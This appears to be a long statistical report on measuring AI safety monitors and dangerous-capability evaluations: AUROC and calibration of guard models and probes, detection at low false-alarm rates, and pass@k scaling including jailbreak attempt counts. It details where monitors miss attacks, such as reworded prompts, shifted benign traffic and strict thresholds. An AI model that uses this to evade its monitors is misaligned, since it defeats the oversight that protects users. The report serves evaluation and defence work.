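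Here k is 99 and the standard error is 0.016, so the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC is 0.95 ± 1.96 × 0.016, or about 0.92 to 0.98. Planners use the standard error formula in reverse to find the sample size for a target precision. Earlier papers did this by iteration, but *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (2026) shows that ordinary algebra is enough.

Under the equal-spread binormal model, the TPR at a 1% FPR is Φ(√2·Φ⁻¹(c) − 2.33), where c is the AUROC. This gives a TPR of 0.37 for an AUROC of 0.92 and 0.72 for 0.98, so a monitor in this range might miss anywhere from just over a quarter to nearly two thirds of attacks. Pavlou's formula, which suits the binormal model better, gives the AUROC a standard error of 0.014, but the TPR still ranges from 0.38 to 0.69.

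All of these figures assume that the benign and harmful scores have equal spreads. If the standard deviation of the benign scores could be anything from half to twice that of the harmful scores, the range becomes 0.07 to 0.87. With 1,000 items of each kind, the equal-spread range would shrink to between 0.45 and 0.56, but the uncertainty about the spreads would remain.

Measuring the operating point directly is not much use with only 100 benign items. If the developer sets the threshold just above the highest benign score, the test shows no false alarms, but the true FPR could plausibly be from 0.03% to 3.6%.

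## Experiments on harmful-content classifiers

For the COVID-19 risks, the recovered beta distribution was close to the published histogram except in the upper tail. Harmful-content classifiers meet the method's assumptions less well. In experiments from 2026, language models used as moderators were poorly calibrated, and several appear to score almost everything near 0 or 1. Monitors with similar AUROCs also caught very different shares of attacks at low false-positive rates, and thresholds often gave too many false alarms when the benign traffic changed.

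### Calibration

For the Safety-Flag benchmark, Hu gave moderators the same set of about 1,400 items, about half of them harmful, and recorded the probability each moderator assigned to the answer "flag". The table covers five general-purpose language models. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence in its decisions and the share of those decisions that are correct. The last column gives the error on held-out items after temperature scaling.

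| Model | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | Calibration error | Fitted temperature | Error after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 9.0 | 0.118 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 5.7 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 8.1 | 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 6.2 | 0.037 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 2.7 | 0.048 |

OLMo has the lowest calibration error in the table but misses more than half of the harmful items. Its error is 0.063 on benign items and 0.310 on harmful ones. Llama has the opposite problem, with an error of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones.

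These figures also bound the models' mean scores. Llama is right on 54% of items. If it is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its calibration error, or about 0.90. It flags 89% of the items, so its mean score must then be between 0.79 and 0.90. The same reasoning puts OLMo's mean score between 0.20 and 0.47. A reader who took the mean score for the base rate would get two very different estimates for the same items, neither equal to the true value of about 0.5.

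Temperature scaling pulls these overconfident scores towards 0.5. With Llama's temperature of 9.0, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.62 and a score of 0.01 becomes 0.38. The decisions, the order of the items and the AUROC stay the same, but the mean score can change. Two reports on the same monitor, one written before scaling and one after, could therefore give the same AUROC but different means.

Temperature scaling doesn't make the mean score a reliable estimate of the base rate. Hu's items are balanced, so scores that move towards 0.5 also move towards the base rate. On traffic with 1% harmful items, the scores would still move towards 0.5, although a calibrated monitor's mean score would be 0.01. Correcting for a new base rate requires shifting all the log-odds in one direction, which a single temperature can't do.

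Even a calibration error of zero would not guarantee that the mean score matches the base rate of harmful items, because Hu's measure uses confidence in the decision rather than the score itself. Suppose a monitor gives half its items a score of 0.8, and all of these are harmful. It gives the other half a score of 0.2, and 40% of these are harmful. The monitor is 80% confident in every decision and right 80% of the time overall, so its calibration error is zero. Its mean score is 0.5, but the base rate is 0.7.

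Hu also tested four guard models, which are language models trained to classify harmful content. On benchmarks without known overlap with their training data, the guard models were better calibrated than the general-purpose models, with an average calibration error of 0.13 compared with 0.205. Calibration error for individual guard models ranged from 0.076 for Aegis to 0.178 for ShieldGemma.

A guard can classify accurately and still give poor probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares guards by F1, which combines precision and recall into a score out of 100. WildGuard scores 84.83, close to the best guard's 84.91, but ranks worse on the Brier score and on log-likelihood, which heavily penalises confident mistakes.

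A general-purpose model's scores also depend on the operator's instructions. In one test, Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On a benchmark of moral judgements, OLMo went from missing 80% of the harmful items to missing 2%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. A mean score measured with one version of the instructions may therefore be of little use for predicting scores with another.

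### The shape of guard and probe scores

Papers on guard models and probes seldom publish a histogram or quantiles of the scores, so most of the evidence about how the scores are distributed is indirect. It suggests that some moderation models' scores cluster at both ends of the range.

How a guard produces its verdict limits which scores are possible. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares two designs, one of which has the guard write out its reasoning and give a verdict in the last line. An operator who uses only that verdict has just two possible scores, 0 and 1.

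Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, skips the reasoning and calculates a probability in a single pass. Its log-odds can lie anywhere between −10 and 10, so its scores can be intermediate or very close to 0 or 1. The design alone doesn't show where scores on real traffic would fall.

A monitor that gives only scores of 0 and 1 can't be calibrated unless it never makes a mistake, so the theorem of Sadatsafavi and colleagues doesn't apply to it. But its mean score and AUROC are very informative for a reader who also knows the base rate m. The mean score is simply the share of items flagged, and the AUROC c is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2. Solving these two equations gives

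TPR = mean + (1 − m)(2c − 1) and FPR = mean − m(2c − 1)

With a mean of 0.5, a base rate of 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.90, the TPR is 0.90 and the FPR is 0.10. The monitor has no other useful operating point, so an operator who needs an FPR of 1% can't use it.

The Safety-Flag results suggest that some models' scores bunch near 0 and 1 even when intermediate scores are possible. If Gemma is overconfident at every level, its average confidence is 0.995. Its scores are then an average of 0.005 from 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, so at most 5% of them lie between 0.1 and 0.9. A calibrated monitor with similar accuracy would have many more intermediate scores. For example, a calibrated monitor with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) score distribution has a mean score of 0.5 and gives the right decision 82% of the time, close to Gemma's 83%, but 59% of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Assuming calibration to recover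 a beta distribution for Gemma would therefore greatly overestimate its share of intermediate scores.

OLMo's average confidence, calculated the same way, is only about 0.81, so its scores on the same items must be much more spread out than Gemma's.

There is less evidence about other peaks. *FlexGuard* (2026) has a model assign a numerical risk score by matching content to written rules, with a separate rule for content it judges safe. These scores could bunch at the levels the rules describe, but only a histogram would show whether they do.

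Ties may be rare among probe scores. Gao checked several probe-based monitors and found no test score exactly equal to a threshold. This fits the theorem's requirement that the distribution have no jumps, but it is evidence only about scores at those thresholds. It doesn't show that the scores follow a beta or logit-normal distribution.

### Detection at low false-alarm rates

The monitor for high-stakes inputs described earlier had an AUROC of 0.957 but detected only 64% of its targets when its false-positive rate (FPR) was limited to 5%. Most of that shortfall comes from how Gao set the threshold, which had to keep the FPR below 5% with 95% confidence. Because only 69 benign inputs were available for calibration, the threshold had to be the highest score among them. A new benign input scores above the highest of 69 others about one time in 70. The FPR on the test set was 0.7%, so the 64%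 was measured at a much stricter threshold than a 5% FPR requires.

The next table compares the two monitors with the equal-spread binormal model. The last column is the TPR that the model predicts from each monitor's AUROC and actual FPR.

| Monitor and budget | AUROC | Actual FPR | Actual TPR | Binormal TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs, 5% | 0.957 | 0.7% | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| High-stakes inputs, 10% | 0.957 | 2.3% | 0.74 | 0.67 |
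| Refusals, 5% | 0.935 | 2.4% | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Refusals, 10% | 0.935 | 9.1% | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Both monitors did at least about as well as the binormal curve predicts, and better at the lowest false-positive rates. The comparison is rough for the high-stakes monitor, because an FPR of 0.7% is about two false alarms in the whole test. Still, these results show that an AUROC of 0.957 leaves many misses at strict thresholds even without an unusually weak tail, and that a small calibration set forces the threshold to be stricter than the operator intended. In another of Gao's tests, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.874 had only 23 independent benign cases for calibration, too few to certify any threshold at either budget.

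A small difference in AUROC can come with a large difference in detection. For high-stakes inputs, a monitor that used only the text had an AUROC of 0.940, and adding the language model's internal activity raised it to 0.957. At the 5% budget, the TPR rose from 0.38 to 0.64, while the actual FPR rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

Gao tested three monitors on each of these two tasks. At the 5% budget, no monitor detected less than one with a lower AUROC on the same task. This supports using AUROC for a first comparison of monitors built for the same task and tested on the same items.

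In one experiment, Gao retrained the refusal monitor to maximise only the area under the ROC curve where the FPR is below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget its TPR rose from 0.778 to 0.811 and its FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer choosing by AUROC would have rejected the version that worked better at that budget. However, Gao had already seen the test results and treats the finding as exploratory. When Gao retrained the monitor for the 5% budget, its TPR fell from 0.719 to 0.574.

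### From single attempts to whole tasks

The agent monitor that detected none of 38 positive cases had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts by the agent. For the detection rate, Gao instead grouped up to ten attempts at the same task into one case. A case has a false alarm if any of its safe attempts scores above the threshold, and a detection if any of its unsafe attempts does.

Grouping attempts raises the false-alarm rate, as in the earlier example of a task with ten steps. If each of n safe attempts has probability p of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is

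1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5%, the rate is 23% for five attempts, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. To keep the rate for ten attempts at 5%, the operator would have to reduce p to 0.51%. The threshold then depends on the top half-percent of benign scores, which have almost no effect on the AUROC.

Grouping also gives unsafe attempts several chances to set off an alarm, but Gao's data suggest that this didn't help detection enough. Gao regrouped the same scores from a monitor that read only the visible text, and set a new threshold for each group size. At the 5% budget, the TPR was 36% with one attempt per case, 19% with three, 9% with five and 5% with ten. These rates come from few positive cases, with 14 at one attempt and 38 at ten.

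Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, got better results by setting thresholds for whole sequences from the start. They tracked a safety score as a language model generated its output and flagged the sequence if the score crossed the threshold at any step. They chose the threshold on held-out sequences, counting each sequence once. False alarms stayed within the budget in both of their tests on harmful content.

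Detection depended on the scoring model. On the FineHarm dataset, where the scoring model had trained on similar examples, the monitor caught nearly all harmful sequences. On conversations from human red-teamers, scored by the guard model Llama Guard, it caught fewer than 80%. Setting the threshold on the right unit controlled false alarms but couldn't make up for weaker scores.

### New kinds of traffic

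Schirmer and colleagues took their calibration and test sequences from the same source. Tehabsim and colleagues tested what happens when the benign traffic changes. They set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 curated instructions, then applied them to benign prompts from real users. One detector's FPR rose to between 12% and 27%, depending on which of four language models it monitored. With Llama-2, the threshold that caught 96.5% of attacks gave an FPR of 24% on the real prompts.

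Changing the wording of prompts can also lower the AUROC. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested monitors that read the internal activity of 15 language models. Every monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on held-out prompts like those in training. One of them, Latent Guard, had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.71 on 2,248 reworded prompts whose surface wording was a poor guide to whether they were harmful. A simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.75 on the same prompts.

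Mishra and colleagues compared the monitors' detection rates at matched false-alarm rates. A monitor that flags more prompts will usually catch more harmful ones, so results at each monitor's own threshold depend on its strictness as well as its ranking ability. For each language model, they set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many benign prompts as the model refused. The median model refused 4.5% of the benign reworded prompts and 32% of the harmful ones. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

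| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, read at the end of the request | 0.62 | 23% |
| Word-count classifier | 0.75 | 24% |
| Latent Guard, read just before the reply | 0.78 | 44% |
| Linear probe | 0.81 | 32% |
| Small neural-network probe | 0.81 | 36% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 40% |

Three monitors have an AUROC of 0.81 and catch between 32% and 40% of harmful prompts. A different monitor catches the most, although its AUROC is lower, at 0.78. On an equal-spread binormal ROC curve with an AUROC of 0.78, the catch rate would be only about 27% at a 4.5% false positive rate.

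The 44% calls for some caution. Mishra and colleagues found that just before the reply, Latent Guard mostly tracks the model's own decision to refuse. They identified refusals by searching replies for listed phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. Of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers, an outside audit found that only 13 gave harmful help. Part of the monitor's apparent lead over the model's refusals therefore comes from refusals that the search missed.

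The choice of benign prompts also affects the false-positive rate (FPR). When the researchers set the linear probe's threshold using only benign prompts with alarming words, the probe flagged 59% of another group of benign prompts. The models refused about 4% of that group. A single FPR averages over the kinds of benign prompt in the test, just as a pooled AUROC averages over kinds of harm.

A probe's AUROC can also stay steady while its false alarms remain a problem. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to later models built from them. On XSTest, a set of prompts in which alarming words appear in both classes, the AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On a separate set, however, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

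### Putting more weight on low false-positive rates

Some of these problems arise because good monitors all have AUROCs close to 1. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that probes trained on 32 labelled examples already had near-maximum AUROCs on some public datasets. They built six harder datasets and reported 1 − AUROC, which makes differences between good probes easier to see. On one of these datasets, which tests whether factual statements are true, 1 − AUROC fell from 0.18 to 0.056 as the language model grew from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

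That scale suits the limits derived earlier. For a calibrated monitor with an AUROC of c, the lowest possible TPR at a small FPR α is α/(2(1 − c)), so halving the error, 1 − c, doubles the guaranteed TPR. But with an error of 0.056, the guaranteed TPR at a 1% FPR is still only 9%.

Log-space AUROC, the area on a logarithmic FPR scale that *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* uses, deals with low false-positive rates more directly. Scaled so that a perfect monitor gets 1, the measure is

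log-space AUROC = (1/ln 100) × ∫ TPR(α)/α dα, for α from 0.001 to 0.1

This is the average TPR when every tenfold range of FPR counts equally. A monitor that guesses at random gets about 0.02. The three binormal curves with an AUROC of 0.95 get about 0.75 when the harmful scores are twice as spread out as the benign ones, 0.51 when the spreads are equal, and 0.28 when the benign scores are twice as spread out.

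Real probes with similar average AUROCs can differ just as much at low false-positive rates. On the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the paper's new probe had an AUROC of 98.2%, averaged over two biology test sets, and a competing probe had 95.8%. On the harder set, biology conversations that either break or respect a safety policy, their log-space AUROCs, which give more weight to low false-positive rates, were 68.3% and 19.6%.

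On the easier biology set, where the benign items are ordinary chatbot conversations, a high AUROC came with good detection at low false-positive rates. The new probe's log-space AUROC was 96.0% and the rival's was 93.4%. The two measures can differ only slightly when harmful and benign items are easy to tell apart.

In the chemistry tests, AUROC depended heavily on the choice of benign items. The harmful items were the same throughout, and the new probe's average AUROC was 98.7%. Its log-space AUROC was 99.9% against science exam questions but 68.0% against real users' harmless chemistry questions. Most of the traffic that a chemistry service would need to monitor would be questions like those from real users.

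Log-space AUROC only partly solves the problem, because many curves share each value. Together with the ordinary AUROC, it would usually be enough to find both parameters of a binormal curve, including the ratio of the two spreads. If the curve isn't binormal, it doesn't give the TPR at any particular threshold.

It also needs many benign items. One of the chemistry test sets has only 50, so the lowest nonzero FPR it can measure is 2%. About 65% of the logarithmic range from 0.1% to 10% lies below that point. Most of the result then depends on how many harmful items score above the highest-scoring benign item, so replacing that item could change the result substantially.

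## Success rates in dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests an AI model on tasks such as exploiting a software flaw or working for hours without supervision, whereas a monitor scores items that someone else produces. Reports often reduce the evaluation's results to a mean success rate, which is the chance that one attempt at a randomly chosen task succeeds. But an attacker can try many times, and the chance of at least one success then depends on how the success rates are spread across tasks.

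### What the scores measure

When a task is scored as success or failure, the model usually attempts it several times, and the task's score is the share of attempts that succeed. Other tasks are scored with a rubric grade or a continuous measure, such as how fast a program runs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the evaluation group METR, converts these scores to success or failure with a threshold for each task, chosen to represent human performance. Before that conversion, a grade is not a probability of success, so a mean grade of 0.10 could come from a model that gets a tenth of the way through every task and finishes none.

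METR then models the chance of success as an S-shaped function of how long the task takes a skilled person. If the logarithms of those times were normally distributed, the modelled success rates would follow a logit-normal distribution. Actual success rates also differ between tasks of the same length.

A plain capability test has no AUROC, because it has no harmful and benign classes to compare. An analyst can define one by treating successful and failed attempts as the two classes and scoring each attempt by its task's true success rate. These scores are calibrated by definition, since 30% of attempts at a task with a success rate of 0.3 succeed. The AUROC is then the probability that a random successful attempt came from a task with a higher success rate than a random failed attempt did, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 if every task has the same success rate and 1 if every task's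 rate is either 0 or 1.

In practice, the true rates are unknown, and estimating them from the same attempts used to compute the AUROC inflates it. Suppose every task has a true success rate of 0.10 and the model attempts each task ten times. The true AUROC is 0.5, but by chance some tasks will have no successes and others two or three. Scoring each attempt by its task's observed success rate therefore gives an AUROC of about 0.78.

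### Repeated attempts

If attempts are independent and a task has success rate p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@k is the average of this chance over all tasks. The table compares three distributions of success rates with the same mean.

| Success rates, mean 0.10 | AUROC | At least one success in 10 attempts | Success in all 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
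| Every task has rate 0.10 | 0.50 | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 0.96 | 26% | 1.3% |
| A tenth of tasks have rate 1, the rest 0 | 1 | 10% | 10% |

The third column matters most to an attacker who needs one working exploit, and the last matters most to someone who needs the model to work every time. The AUROC separates these three cases, but it is much less useful for the next three distributions, which all have a mean of about 0.10 and an AUROC of about 0.96.

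| Success rates | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 10% | 26% | 41% | 53% |
| 9.2% of tasks always succeed, the rest have rate 0.9% | 10% | 17% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 17.3% of tasks have rate 0.58, the rest 0 | 10% | 17% | 17% | 17% |

The last two rows have the same success rates after one attempt and after ten. After 100 attempts, the rates are 63% and 17%, because most tasks have a 0.9% chance of success per attempt in the first case and 0 in the second. That difference has little effect on the mean or the AUROC.

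Another possible summary is the correlation between two attempts at the same task. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) uses the mean and this correlation to choose a beta distribution, for which the correlation is 1/(α + β + 1). The correlation can also be estimated from how often both of two attempts succeed, without assuming a family of distributions. The correlations for the table's three rows are 0.50, 0.91 and 0.53, so they would distinguish the second row from the others but would barely distinguish the first from the third.

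Pass@k overstates the danger if the attacker can't tell which attempt worked. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2026) measures the difference between how often at least one of a model's many answers is correct and how often an imperfect checker selects a correct one. An attacker can easily recognise an exploit that opens a locked system, but may not be able to tell a flawed laboratory protocol from a sound one until someone tries it.

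The mean is more informative about an attacker who has many possible targets. Given a fixed number of attempts on a pool of problems, a model can keep trying each problem until it succeeds, or move on after every failure and come back later. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) prove that moving on solves more problems on average, whatever the distribution of success rates. While untried problems remain, each attempt succeeds at the mean rate, so an attacker with a thousand interchangeable targets and a mean of 0.10 can expect a success about every ten attempts. For an attacker who needs one particular target, the success rate on that target matters instead.

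### Power laws from success rates near zero

On any one task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averages over many tasks often improve much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied two data sets in which the average followed a power law:

−log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b)

Once the model has solved most tasks, the left side is close to the share still unsolved. In the first data set, seven small Pythia language models made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 competition mathematics problems. In the second, attackers tried to jailbreak leading models of 2024 (get past their safeguards) using 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. They stopped at the first success or after 10,000 attempts.

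| Data | Smallest exponent b | Largest exponent b |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.194 (Pythia 70M) | 0.370 (Pythia 12B) |
| Jailbreaking | 0.256 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.492 (GPT-4o mini) |

For large k, halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is about 36 times for the smallest exponent in the table and 4 times for the largest. According to the fitted curves, 10,000 attempts would jailbreak GPT-4o mini on 96% of the requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 55%.

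Schaeffer and colleagues explain the power law by the number of tasks with success rates near zero. After k attempts, the unsolved tasks are mostly those with rates below about 1/k. If the density of success rates near zero is approximately C·p^(b−1), the share of tasks with rates below 1/k is proportional to k^(−b), and so is the unsolved share. They prove that this density produces the power law, with a = C·Γ(b), and that under mild conditions only a density of this form near zero does.

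For a beta distribution, the exponent b equals α. All the exponents in the table are below 1, so the density grows without limit as the success rate approaches zero. Meir and colleagues point out that the average number of attempts needed to solve a random task is then infinite.

Under a logit-normal distribution, the share of tasks with success rates below 1/k eventually falls faster than any power law in k, because the log-odds are normally distributed. A beta and a logit-normal recovered from the same mean and AUROC will therefore give unsolved shares that eventually differ by a growing factor as the number of attempts increases.

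The standard beta did not fit these data well because it covers the whole range from 0 to 1, while the Schaeffer team found that the highest success rate in a data set was often only 0.01 or 0.1. They instead fitted scaled versions of the beta and of the similar Kumaraswamy distribution. These have a third parameter, the highest possible rate, so a mean and an AUROC are not enough to determine them.

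The attackers eventually jailbroke one model, Llama 3 8B, on every request, and the share of requests that had not yet succeeded fell faster than a power law would. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of requests with extremely low success rates.

### A better way to fit the beta

Schaeffer and colleagues also proposed forecasting pass@k by fitting a distribution to the success rates, rather than fitting a straight line (a power law) to the results on logarithmic axes. Several of the same researchers criticised both methods in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, October 2025). They note that the points all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and that the power law may appear only at values of k beyond the data. When extended, the lines often predicted success rates above 100%. The earlier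 distributional method sorted the observed success rates into bins, which put too much weight near zero and made its forecasts too low.

The new method fits a beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts on each task. It also gives the next attempt to a task with the fewest successes so far, because the hardest tasks largely determine success at large k. In one simulation, 64 tasks had success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each method had 256 attempts in total. When both methods divided the attempts equally among tasks, the typical error in the forecast for 1,000 attempts was about 17 percentage points for the old method and 0.4 for the new one.

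That simulation favours the new method, because an even spread is a beta distribution. But the new method also gave the most accurate forecasts on real data from mathematics, programming and jailbreaking. Kazdan and colleagues found that adding the highest possible rate as a third parameter did not improve predictions, although the earlier paper described it as critical for a good fit.

### How much a few attempts can determine

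A distribution of success rates that fits the results of a few attempts per task may not predict the results of many more. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n attempts at each task determine only the first n moments of this distribution, which are the averages of p, p², …, pⁿ, where p is a task's success rate. Adding more tasks makes the estimates of those averages more precise but doesn't determine any higher moments.

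For example, suppose a model makes three attempts at each task. If the success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected share of tasks with zero, one, two or three successes is a quarter each. These shares are the same if half the tasks have a success rate of 0.211 and half have 0.789. Testing more tasks with three attempts each therefore can't distinguish the two cases, although their AUROCs are 0.83 and 0.79. After 100 attempts per task, about 1% of tasks would remain unsolved in the first case and practically none in the second.

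Singh and Singh measured this uncertainty on public data with 10,000 attempts per task, enough to closely approximate the true answer. For Llama-3-70B on competition mathematics, a test with a very large number of tasks but only 16 attempts at each could only narrow the share of problems unsolved within 1,000 attempts to between 0.003% and 7.6%. The full data gave 3.1%. With 64 attempts per task, the range narrowed to between 3.08% and 3.19%.

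They also fitted a beta distribution to the expected results of 64 attempts per task and used it to forecast the share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. On the mathematics problems, the forecasts were 33% and 43% too high for two versions of Llama 3. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the forecast was too low by a factor of at least 85. One of the 127 problems accounted for almost all the remaining failures. The model solved it in 13 of 10,000 attempts, while every other problem had a success rate above 0.2. The beta was fitted mainly to these easier problems, so it assigned almost no probability to success rates as low as the hard problem's.

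A beta did much better in Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*. They fitted mixtures of one to four betas to 104 combinations of model and benchmark in mathematics and science, and let a standard statistical criterion choose the number. It chose a single beta 95% of the time. Many of the benchmarks had only about 30 tasks, too few to justify extra parameters unless the improvement was large. The stronger evidence comes from 3,600 graduate-level science questions, where the criterion chose one beta for all four models with five attempts per question. Forecasts beyond the observed number of attempts were off by less than one percentage point on average. (Their measure "AUC@k" is an average of pass@1 to pass@k, unrelated to AUROC.)

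### Tasks the model can never do

If success rates follow a beta distribution, enough attempts will solve every task, because the distribution puts no probability on a rate of exactly zero. Kazdan and colleagues give an example in which half the tasks have a success rate of 0.3 and the other half are impossible. The mean is 0.15, the AUROC is 0.79, and no number of attempts can solve more than half the tasks. The beta distribution with the same mean and AUROC is roughly Beta(0.80, 4.5), which predicts that 100 attempts per task will solve 92% of the tasks.

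In that example, Kazdan and colleagues' fitting method also overestimated pass@k when it divided a small number of attempts equally among tasks. Concentrating attempts on the unsolved tasks corrected the error quickly, because repeated failures there pull the fitted beta distribution towards zero. Kazdan and colleagues also tried a model that adds a group of tasks with a success rate of zero.

Real data can contain many tasks with no successes. Llama-3-70B failed all 10,000 attempts at 87 of 140 CodeContests programming problems. Even so, the beta distribution fitted by Singh and Singh worked well at 1,000 attempts. It forecast that 72% of problems would remain unsolved, compared with 68% or 71% in the data, depending on how they treated the problems with no successes. By putting much of its mass very close to zero, a beta can approximate a group of tasks with a success rate of exactly zero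 over a limited range of attempts. The approximation breaks down at much larger numbers of attempts, or when a fit to only a few attempts has put the mass in the wrong place.

No finite test can show that a success rate is exactly zero. As *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) notes, a task that succeeds one time in ten has a 43% chance of remaining unsolved after eight runs. Even 10,000 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 0.03%, which would matter if an attacker could make a million attempts.

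### Success rates of recent agents

Cybersecurity results from 2026 give clear evidence of separate peaks. *CWE-bench* (2026) gives AI agents four attempts at each of 250 defensive tasks that involve repairing security flaws. Defence draws on some of the same skills as attack, though it isn't itself a dangerous capability.

| Agent | Solved in all four attempts | Solved in some | Solved in none | Pass@4 |
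|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 138 | 44 | 68 | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 132 | 66 | 52 | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92 | 92 | 66 | 73.6% |

No single-peaked distribution of success rates fits the row for GPT-6 Astra. If the only peak were at 1, the density would rise from 0 to 1, and the agent would be expected to fail all four attempts on at most 20% of tasks. The actual share was 27%. If the peak were below 1, there would be too few tasks on which the agent succeeds every time. The same reasoning rules out a single peak for the other two agents.

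A beta can have peaks at both 0 and 1, so it passes this first test. Beta(0.17, 0.095) reproduces the three counts for GPT-6 Astra, and Beta(0.38, 0.31) reproduces those for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Matching them is easy because the counts have a fixed total, so only two can vary freely, and a beta has two parameters. The difference in mean success rate between the two agents is a harder test because it wasn't used in the fit. The fitted betas give a difference of 8.7 percentage points, reasonably close to the reported 6.6. However, four attempts per task can't show whether the unsolved tasks have success rates of 5% or 0.

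The ranking of two models can reverse if a task counts as solved when any of several attempts succeeds. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can keep building on their own work, a skill that matters for autonomy. Each model had four runs on each of 69 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 49 runs (17.8%) and Gemini 4 Argon in 28 (10.1%). But Gemini solved 19 tasks at least once (27.5%) and Claude 17 (24.6%), because more of Claude's successes were repeats on the same tasks.

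Gemini's two percentages fit very different distributions of success rates across tasks. One is roughly Beta(0.41, 3.6), which predicts that Gemini would solve 75% of the tasks if given 100 attempts at each. Another gives 40% of tasks a success rate of 0.25 and the rest a rate of 0, so Gemini would solve only 40% with the same number of attempts. The beta distribution predicts about 52 solved tasks, but all the models tested solved only 31 between them, so Gemini would have to solve at least 21 tasks that no model solved in the experiment. That could happen, but the four runs provide little support for it.

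In a third experiment, from *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, a coding agent built on a small model failed all eight runs at 83 of 128 tasks. Modified versions of the agent then made another eight runs at each of those 83 tasks and solved seven of them, succeeding in 10 of 664 runs (1.5%). The paper attributes these successes to chance rather than to the modifications, so the new runs serve as a small check on forecasts for the original agent.

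The original agent succeeded in 20.2% of its runs. A beta distribution with that mean and the same share of tasks unsolved after eight runs is roughly Beta(0.10, 0.39). It predicts a 1.2% success rate in the new runs and five or six newly solved tasks, which is close to the actual results. The beta therefore worked well when the number of runs doubled, but going from eight runs to 1,000 is a much greater extrapolation, and 76 of the tasks still had no success after 16 runs.

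In tests of offensive hacking on the benchmarks Cybench and Intercode, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found tasks that agents solved in some attempts but not in others. It suggests that pass@10 may be a better measure when one success is enough. Publishing how many tasks had zero successes, one success, two successes and so on would let readers calculate pass@k for every k up to the number of attempts, without assuming a family of distributions.

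METR has published the results of individual runs from its autonomy evaluations in two releases. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), one contains 41,629 runs on 170 tasks and the other 24,008 runs on 228 tasks, with some overlap. Analysts can use these data to plot each model's distribution of success rates across tasks and test directly whether a beta or logit-normal distribution fits. They need to allow for the number of runs per task, because a task with four runs has only five possible observed success rates, whatever its true rate.

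## What reports on deployed monitors disclose and omit

In a small sample of the figures that companies publish about safety monitors on live traffic, mostly Anthropic's, none was a mean score or an AUROC. The most common figure was a flag rate, the share of traffic on which a monitor raises an alarm. Readers can use a flag rate to estimate how many alarms to expect at the monitor's actual threshold, which they can't work out from the mean and AUROC. They still can't tell how many of those alarms are real or how much harm the monitor misses.

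### Seven published figures

Six of the seven figures in the table below are about Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a classifier system on traffic to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describe the safeguards on two later releases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes a classifier that Anthropic added between those releases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers a search through old transcripts. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* summarises how Anthropic monitors the AI agents its staff use.

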